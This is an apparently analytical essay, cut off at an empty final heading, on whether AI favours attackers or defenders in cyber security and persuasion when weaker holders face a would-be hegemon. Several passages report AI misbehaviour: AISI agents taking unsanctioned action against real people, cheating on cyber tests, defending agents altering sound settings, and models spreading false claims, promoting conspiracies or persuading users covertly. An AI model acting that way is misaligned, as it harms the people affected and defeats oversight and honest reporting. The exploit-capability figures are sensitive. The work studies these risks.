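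In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long and the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

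The estimate for the strongest models is very uncertain because AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without a limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The expert completion times are also uncertain, because AISI measured them for just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI has also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, which could make some scores too high.

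A shorter doubling time doesn't by itself shift the balance toward attack, because the tasks measure skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and defenders also need to find them. But faster progress leaves less time to respond. If a group of holders took a year to agree on a common defense, then at the February rate, attackers' AI could by the end handle tasks about six times as long as when the talks began.

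### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Other tests use real software, so they don't rely on planted weaknesses, which may be unusually easy to find. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, ran one such test, called FrontierCyber. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

It matters to holders which part of an attack AI is getting better at, and two of Anthropic's tests help to separate the parts. In the first, a model must find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and exploit it as far as it can. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. In the second, the model receives crashes that an earlier model found in Firefox and must turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic later ran both tests on Claude Mythos 5.1.

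| Model | Open-source targets in which it found a flaw | Open-source targets it fully exploited | Firefox attempts that gave a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The last three models find flaws about equally often but differ greatly in how well they can exploit them. This is mildly good news for a holder whose AI is a little behind the hegemon's, because a defender has to find and repair flaws but doesn't usually need to exploit them. If the best models are pulling ahead mainly in exploitation, a slightly weaker model may still do most of a defender's searching.

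In the first test, a model gets credit for a target as soon as it finds any flaw in it, so two models with the same score may have found different flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Scores near 80 percent may also be close to the highest achievable on this test, which would hide real differences between the models. Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection, so a 98 percent success rate doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 can break into 98 percent of browsers.

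### Tests that also score defense

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. One agent on each team defended its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54 percent of cases, and attackers gained access in 28 percent. Under stricter definitions of success, defenders no longer had a clear lead. 24 percent of defenders patched a flaw and kept their services running throughout, and 15 percent did both and also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28 percent.

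With only 46 machines, the first of the two stricter comparisons is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack, so it isn't evidence that the two are equal. The definitions also count a defender that patched nothing as a failure, even if nobody broke in. Attackers entered 13 of the 46 machines, so 33 stayed safe, some without any patch. A holder that only wants to survive would care most about those 33, although attackers with more than 15 minutes might have entered many of them.

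The matches do show how a defender can harm itself. Of the eleven matches with a winner, only three were won by capturing the opponent's data, and uptime decided the rest. Defending agents often changed settings that were already fine, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect the agents. This problem matters more than the exact percentages, because two of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the agent software and Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models.

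AISI reported that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. This is evidence against the assumption that holders have obedient AI. A holder that gives an AI full control of its defenses has to consider what else the AI might do with that control.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested defense without an attacker in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Competing AI systems searched real open-source programs into which the organizers had inserted flaws. In the final, they found 77 percent of these flaws and patched 61 percent, or about four-fifths of those they found. Because the organizers planted the flaws, they could calculate the share that every system missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of human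 inspection. Even at face value, patching 61 percent is well short of saturation, since it would leave a large attacker about four of every ten flaws.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench more closely resembles a defended company. Its simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker, and employees who vary in how careful they are. In tests Anthropic reported in July 2026, Mythos 5 solved 47 percent of nine scenarios on average and Opus 5 solved 34 percent. Opus 5's rate on The Last Ones was much higher, at eight in ten, but the scenarios differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to monitoring. The benchmark also scores only the attacker, so it doesn't measure what the monitoring would cost a defender.

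The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* provides some of the missing costs, though it describes a pilot, not a controlled trial. Over a month, teams from nine government organizations used AI to search their public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, and repaired all the critical weaknesses. That price excludes the staff who checked the findings, and AI produced possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them. A small holder may therefore be able to afford the search but lack the staff to deal with the results.

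### Defending with a weaker model

Holders who use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, don't depend on a provider, but these models are less capable than the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

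Open models can lag by fewer months and still be as far behind in ability, if progress has sped up. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. At the same rate, the lag in 2025 meant that they could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, so the difference has narrowed somewhat. But if the doubling time has since fallen to three months, closed models can now handle tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long, and the difference hasn't narrowed.

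The lag also depends on whether one compares models' best attempts or their average ones. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on average it reached only step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best US models did so for 20 flaws on average.

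An aspiring hegemon that develops AI may be further ahead than these comparisons suggest, because the comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic has described two internal models that it has no plans to release. A holder with an open-weight model trails these models by the usual lag plus their lead over public models.

How much this hurts a defender depends on the job. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code if people organized the work well. Open-weight models are also much cheaper. AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, a poor holder could get about 45 times as much routine defensive work for the same money, though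 the real cost of running an open-weight model may differ. The savings don't help with flaws that the cheaper model can't find however often it tries, which are the ones a hegemon would want to use.

Renting a stronger model for defense can fill part of the gap. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic lets Fable users search source code for flaws but blocks searches of compiled programs, because attackers use those more often. A holder could use Fable to check the open-source software it depends on, but not a commercial program whose source code it can't see. The holder would also depend on Anthropic's continued permission.

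Weaker holders might benefit more if software developers used the best models before attackers could. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to closed models can prepare. During those months, a developer could fix flaws for all its users, including those whose own AI would not have found the flaws.

None of these tests pits a strong attacker against a weaker defender, the case that matters most for resisting a hegemon. AISI's ranges have no active defender, DARPA's contest had no attacker, and Balassone and colleagues gave both sides the same model. Balassone and colleagues' format would be easy to adapt. One team could defend with an open-weight model while the other attacks with the best closed one. The defender could get days to prepare, instead of both teams starting at the same moment. Researchers could then raise the attacker's budget until half its attacks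 succeeded, and divide that budget by the defender's to get an attack ratio.

Repeating the test with larger budgets on both sides would show whether defenders approach saturation. The new test could also include several weak defenders who first work alone and then share every flaw they find. If sharing raised the attack ratio well above what each achieved alone, that would be direct evidence that holders of weaker AI need one another even when none has to fight for another.

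## Randomized trials of AI persuasion and correction

Persuasion trials cover defense better than the cyber tests do, because researchers have had the same AI models both spread false beliefs and correct them. In this domain, an attacker tries to change what people believe, confuse them about what is true, or silence them by cutting their communication channels. A defender tries to keep people's beliefs accurate and their channels open. Nearly all the trials are about changing beliefs, so they provide little evidence on confusion and none on silencing.

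An aspiring hegemon gains a lot if holders think it is harmless, or think nobody else would help resist it, so it may not need to win anyone over.

### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, three experiments with 76,977 responses in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8 points, and models told to offer facts and evidence moved them almost 11. A chat was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message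 written by the same model.

A hegemon's lead in computing power seems to help it less in persuasion than in the search for software flaws. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The team also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. This raised an open-weight model small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Small actors can therefore persuade too, although large developers are still best placed to do the later training that matters most.

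Models persuaded best when they filled a chat with checkable claims, but the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The researchers estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move people by 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

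Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes trials that Hause Lin and colleagues ran around real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100. According to Science in Poland, the effect was nearly three times larger in Canada's 2025 election, and fell by more than half there when the AI couldn't use facts. The effect exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Views of a little-known company or general might be as easy to move as views of that measure. Persuasion should get harder once everyone has a firm opinion of an aspiring hegemon, but by then it may be too late to stop the hegemon.

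Most of the effect fades within a month. About a third of it remained after that time in the voter trials, and 36 to 42 percent in the trials on political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI initially moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This fading gives holders only limited protection, because a hegemon that wants permanent control needs people to be wrong only during the weeks when they could still act together.

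In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That could help a defender, who may mainly need to get holders who already see a threat to act on it. But signing a petition is much easier and safer than joining a coalition against a dangerous opponent.

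### Misleading and correcting with the same model

The best-known trial of AI as a defense is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence fitted to what they had written. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. The team corrected its data in September 2026, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 people. A replication with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), found smaller drops of about 12 percent for conspiracy theories and 6 percent for other beliefs that experts reject.

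Neither trial measured attack. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did, by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and assigning them at random to an AI that argued for it or against it. Three of their four experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of the AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when it argued for the theory |
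|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, misleading and correcting conversations are about equally powerful. If both cost the same, the attack ratio is close to 1:1. Participants also rated the misleading AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

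Correction did better when it followed persuasion. In the first experiment, after people who had just heard the case for a theory talked to an AI that rebutted it, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but conditions favored the correcting AI. The researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, the second AI could answer the first one's specific false claims, and everyone stayed to listen. A real defender may not know that an attack has taken place, or what the victim heard.

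Telling the AI to use only accurate claims reduced the harm by roughly two-thirds and barely weakened correction. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories. Such safeguards restrain people who rent an AI from a careful provider, but not a hegemon whose AI does whatever the hegemon wants.

The results for mock social media posts favor defenders more clearly. Correction made the posts participants drafted much more accurate, while the misleading conversations had little effect on them. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread further than the falsehoods they correct.

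### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers arranged the persuasive conversation, whereas an attacker outside the laboratory has to get people to have one. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a quieter method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

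The eight-week secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 percent of votes and the secret campaign about 1 percent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size.

The secret campaign did badly partly because 40 percent of its targets never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. Those who did encounter it didn't change their views much either. A typical secret mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the topic in the open conversation. Even so, participants in the secret campaign were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using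 it.

This is fairly good news for people who use a provider's AI and so are not holders. A provider that wanted to rule them would find it hard to change their minds through subtle hints alone. It might do better with a model trained to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not use, or on subjects that users raise. The provider can also decide which positions its AI will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give providers influence even if every user had equal access.

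Correction is also limited because people seldom have these conversations. Across nine trials, talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Outside a trial, though, believers seldom ask for the case against their beliefs, and an obedient AI won't press it on a holder who doesn't want to hear it.

### What the trials leave out

These experiments don't cover most of what a determined hegemon might do. Each put one person in conversation with one AI, usually once. None tested a network of thousands of AI-run accounts that pose as neighbors, colleagues or fellow soldiers for a year. Such a network can influence people without winning arguments, by making a rare opinion look common or burying a true warning under many false ones. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2025 that "swarms" of malicious AI could threaten democracy in this way,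 but they didn't measure the effect.

A campaign that reaches a whole society through every channel would be hard to measure with randomized trials, even with unlimited money. These trials compare people who received a message with people who did not. If a campaign changes what newspapers print, or which opinions people dare to voice, it affects both groups, and the comparison misses that part of the effect. The small result for secret persuasion, though good evidence about one chatbot's hints, is therefore poor evidence about such a campaign.

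Paid volunteers may also differ from the people a hegemon would most want to reach. In the voter trials, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who would refuse such a conversation might be harder to persuade, while people who don't realize they are in one might be easier.

### What a holder can do alone

A short warning can partly protect a holder from AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants before they talked to a persuasive AI that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect, and the warnings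 did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally.

An assistant that checks claims during a conversation might help protect people from false ones. Participants in the debater experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. AI did much better in the 2025 trials on political issues, where a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the researchers used these ratings only in their own analysis and didn't show them to participants during the conversation, so the trials didn't test how much live checking would protect people.

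Live checking should work best against fabrication. In the conspiracy experiments, about a third of the misleading AI's effect remained when researchers told it to be accurate, and a fact-checker would probably leave a similar share. A hegemon could argue for its own good intentions using only true statements, so a holder would need an assistant that looks for what the other side has left out. The assistant could also condense the other side's many claims. AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

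Detecting AI-generated content is less useful for arguments than for recordings. Boissin and colleagues found that correction worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that research has not found that labeling AI-written messages makes them less persuasive. Detection matters more for recordings because a recording is evidence only if the recorded event took place.

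When fakes are rare, a detector can flag more genuine recordings than fake ones. Suppose 1 recording in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. Among 10,000 recordings, it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged recordings are fake. A hegemon caught on a genuine video that was flagged could cite the flag as evidence that the video is fake. Cameras that digitally sign what they record would avoid this problem, but only if manufacturers and publishers agree on a standard, so signing would be a shared defense.

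Even a holder with perfectly accurate beliefs is affected by what everyone else believes. In an election split 51 to 49, an attacker can produce a tie by switching one voter in a hundred, and the holder has only one vote. If soldiers believe that the hegemon's opponents started the fighting, the holder's private fact-check won't stop them from following orders. An AI assistant also can't reopen a network or platform that the hegemon has closed, and it can check claims only against sources it can reach. If the hegemon controls those too, the assistant may mistakenly confirm a lie.

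An AI holder can try to correct other people's beliefs, but those people have to trust the correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against common economic misconceptions. It persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. A hegemon could therefore weaken a correction by attacking its source, without having to rebut it.

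The claim that each AI holder can protect itself alone is most plausible for the holder's own beliefs, but it fails where the holder's safety depends on what large numbers of other people think.

### Attacks on the agreement to resist

Holders can't form a coalition until enough of them agree that there is a threat, so that agreement is an obvious target. Take the earlier example of ten holders facing a larger hegemon. At an attack ratio of 3:1, at least six must join to survive. Suppose each independently has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the threat, and joins if it does. The coalition then forms 63 percent of the time. If a persuasion campaign lowers each holder's chance to 40 percent, a shift about as large as that of the open conversation about basic income, the coalition forms only 17 percent of the time. A one-point shift, like that of the secret campaign, lowers the coalition's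 chances only to 61 percent.

At 5:1, where four members are enough, the larger shift lowers the coalition's chances from 95 percent to 62 percent. Information attacks therefore do the most damage where physical or cyber defense is already weak, because holders then need more partners to agree.

The hegemon can also mislead holders about each other's views without changing their own views of the threat. Suppose all ten recognize the danger, but each thinks that only four others do. Each then expects a coalition of five, which would lose at 3:1, so nobody joins. Networks of false accounts seem well suited to this, since they can misrepresent what other people think without convincing anyone of anything else. The holders could counter this by asking one another directly, as long as they have a channel the hegemon hasn't closed and can tell a real partner from an impostor.

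Offense dominance in information thus makes a coalition more necessary but also harder to maintain. Holders need one another to compare what they have heard, warn people whom a private assistant can't reach, and keep communication channels open. But partners' messages take more work to verify, and their promises are easier to fake.

They could avoid some of this by agreeing before an attack on what would oblige them all to act, so that they have less to settle while someone is trying to confuse them. But this recreates the danger of 1914 in a new form, because an attacker able to forge a convincing alarm could set off the whole alliance against the wrong opponent. Requiring several members to confirm the alarm independently would make this harder, but it would also slow the response to a real alarm.

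## Software flaws, patches and encryption in real use

Attacks on software leave better records than attacks on beliefs. A public catalog gives each known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and several organizations list the flaws that attackers have used. These records show how fast people are finding flaws, how slowly fixes reach users, and how much a holder's safety depends on other people's work. They don't provide an attack ratio, since outsiders rarely know what the attackers spent.

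### Twice as many known flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, 2026. CVE.ICU, a tracking site, had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Much of the growth is recent. Zero Day Clock, another public tracker, showed 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. Subtracting that figure from the CVE.ICU total implies roughly 16,000 a month since then.

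Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches that use AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The Linux kernel's developers patched over a thousand that month, according to a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), previewed in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

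The totals have grown partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. They also mix trivial flaws with dangerous ones, which is why Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that the number of bugs fixed in an update is a misleading measure.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a consistent figure from Google in October, an increase of almost 100 percent in the number of exploitations. The 1.4 percent may also be too low, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently published flaws. Zero Day Clock advises against calculating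 such a share, because assigning numbers to more flaws has inflated the total but not the count of exploited ones.

Flaws that AI helped to find don't seem unusually dangerous once they are public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirms that attackers used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

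This evidence has a large gap, since it would not include flaws that a hegemon found with its own AI and saved for later. A flaw normally enters the catalog because someone reported it or caught an attacker using it. A record year also doesn't show that defenders are close to saturation, which in the ten-flaw model means that nothing is left to find. The monthly count has more than doubled since the summer, so there is no sign in it that flaws are running out.

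### From a finding to an installed fix

In the basic software model, a defender that finds a flaw has thereby fixed it. Real users are safe only after several more steps:

1. Someone checks that the reported flaw is real and new.
2. The developer writes a repair and tests that it doesn't break anything else.
3. The developer releases the repair, usually with a public notice.
4. Each organization that runs the program learns of the update and decides when it can afford the interruption.
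5. It installs the update on every affected machine, including the ones it has forgotten about.

AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than fixing them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. By November 2, the model had produced 37,966 possible flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and only 217 as fixed, about 4 percent of the number disclosed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the project had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

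The ledger understates the project's repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. A later count, published on November 30, is also higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws, across 680 open-source projects. The increase from 217 may owe more to better records than to faster repairs, and about seven in eight disclosed flaws still had no confirmed patch.

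Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program, so the two totals aren't comparable. Still, the difference makes sense, because a company that searches its own systems knows how they work and can order its staff to repair them. An open-source maintainer, often a volunteer, first has to decide whether a stranger's report is worth reading. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used in a great many devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities.

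People who find flaws usually give the developer a fixed period to repair them before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Overlapping discoveries favored the defender in the formal model, but only because it treated finding and fixing a flaw as a single step. When a repair is still pending, overlap means that an attacker may already know about the flaw. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow developers, but leaves their users worse off if the developers miss it.

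Releasing a patch creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. By May 2025, the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shrink it further (*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*). The gap was even shorter for OpenEMR, a free medical records program that about 100,000 medical providers use, by its makers' estimate. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program on November 8 and put vulnerable decoy servers online in seven countries. Attacks began within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses.

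The decoys recorded attempted attacks, so they don't measure how many clinics were breached. But many clinics may well have been vulnerable, because organizations install updates slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. According to the NCSC's annual report, even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

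Slow updating leaves a holder vulnerable for longer as attackers speed up. Suppose a holder's software has ten exploited flaws a year and the holder always updates after 14 days. If attacks start five days after disclosure, the holder is vulnerable for 90 days of the year, assuming that no two periods overlap. If they start after one day, it is vulnerable for 130 days, and if the number of exploited flaws also doubles, for 260. A holder that updates within a day avoids all these periods of vulnerability, whatever the attacker's budget. Prompt updating is one of the best things a small holder can do by itself, but it works only if someone has written the update.

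With 100,000 new flaws a year, a small staff also has to know which updates are urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking updates by evidence of exploitation, exposure and likely damage instead of by severity scores. A holder can judge its own exposure, but it learns about exploitation mostly from other people's sensors, which can miss it too. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities when Baines wrote, so a clinic that relied on it would have had no warning.

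### Whether attackers are ahead

In September 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture explained why AI might help attackers more than defenders, at least at first (Chismon, 2026, *One does not simply defend agentically*). Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker's AI can tell whether an exploit worked, so it can try thousands of variations without supervision. A defender's AI often can't tell whether its actions worked. It also works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule may do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes Chismon's remark that some directors would see little difference between an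 outage caused by an attack and one caused by a defensive measure.

In a hypothetical example, a break-in and the defense against it each take 100 hours of skilled work, so the attack ratio is 1:1. If AI takes over 95 of the attacker's hours but only 60 of the defender's, 5 hours of attack offset 40 hours of defense, and the ratio falls to 1:8, even though both sides have the same AI and work faster than before.

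Chismon's argument is strongest for defending a running network. It applies much less to finding flaws in code before release, because a crash reveals a flaw as clearly to a developer as to an attacker, and a developer can test a repair without taking anyone's system down. This may explain why software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September while, as Martin noted, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

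Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already gone further in August, when it said that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). It cited its own tests of the best models and an intrusion in which an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 10 days. A single case can't establish a trend, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. But the case fits Chismon's account, since the speed came from automating work that the attacker could check immediately.

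The lull didn't last. In late November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Many of the attackers combined cheap open models with frameworks that security testers had built for legitimate use. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that one such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission, and that the FBI has seen both criminals and state-backed groups using it. None of the weaknesses was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though a patient hegemon would presumably build quieter ones.

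On December 1, the NCSC issued a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two OpenAI models had just solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, which had no planted route to the goal. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. The agency asked organizations to take whatever they could off the internet and to patch the rest within hours. It also warned against reading the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

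Yet only four weeks earlier, the NCSC had said in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". It reasoned that defenders own the environment, so they can change it, fill it with sensors and decide what counts as normal behavior, though they would have to invest to benefit from this. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly expect the technology to favor attackers in the short term, even if it eventually makes good defense widely available. These judgments are compatible, because an organization may have the stronger position in principle and still lose for several years by using it badly.

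The defender's structural advantage belongs to whoever controls the machines, which for people who rent their AI is mostly the provider.

Official forecasts have sometimes underestimated how quickly AI-driven attacks would develop. In May 2025, the NCSC thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation of July 2026, as the first documented case in which a language model carried out the entire operation. Whether it was "advanced" is debatable, but a holder that planned around the forecast would have had less time than it expected.

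According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, if both sides had comparable tools, the advantage would go to whoever is better at what people still contribute, such as applying niche skills, running physical operations or using insiders. All three favor an aspiring hegemon, which can hire specialists and bribe employees on a scale a small holder can't match.

### Rich and poor defenders

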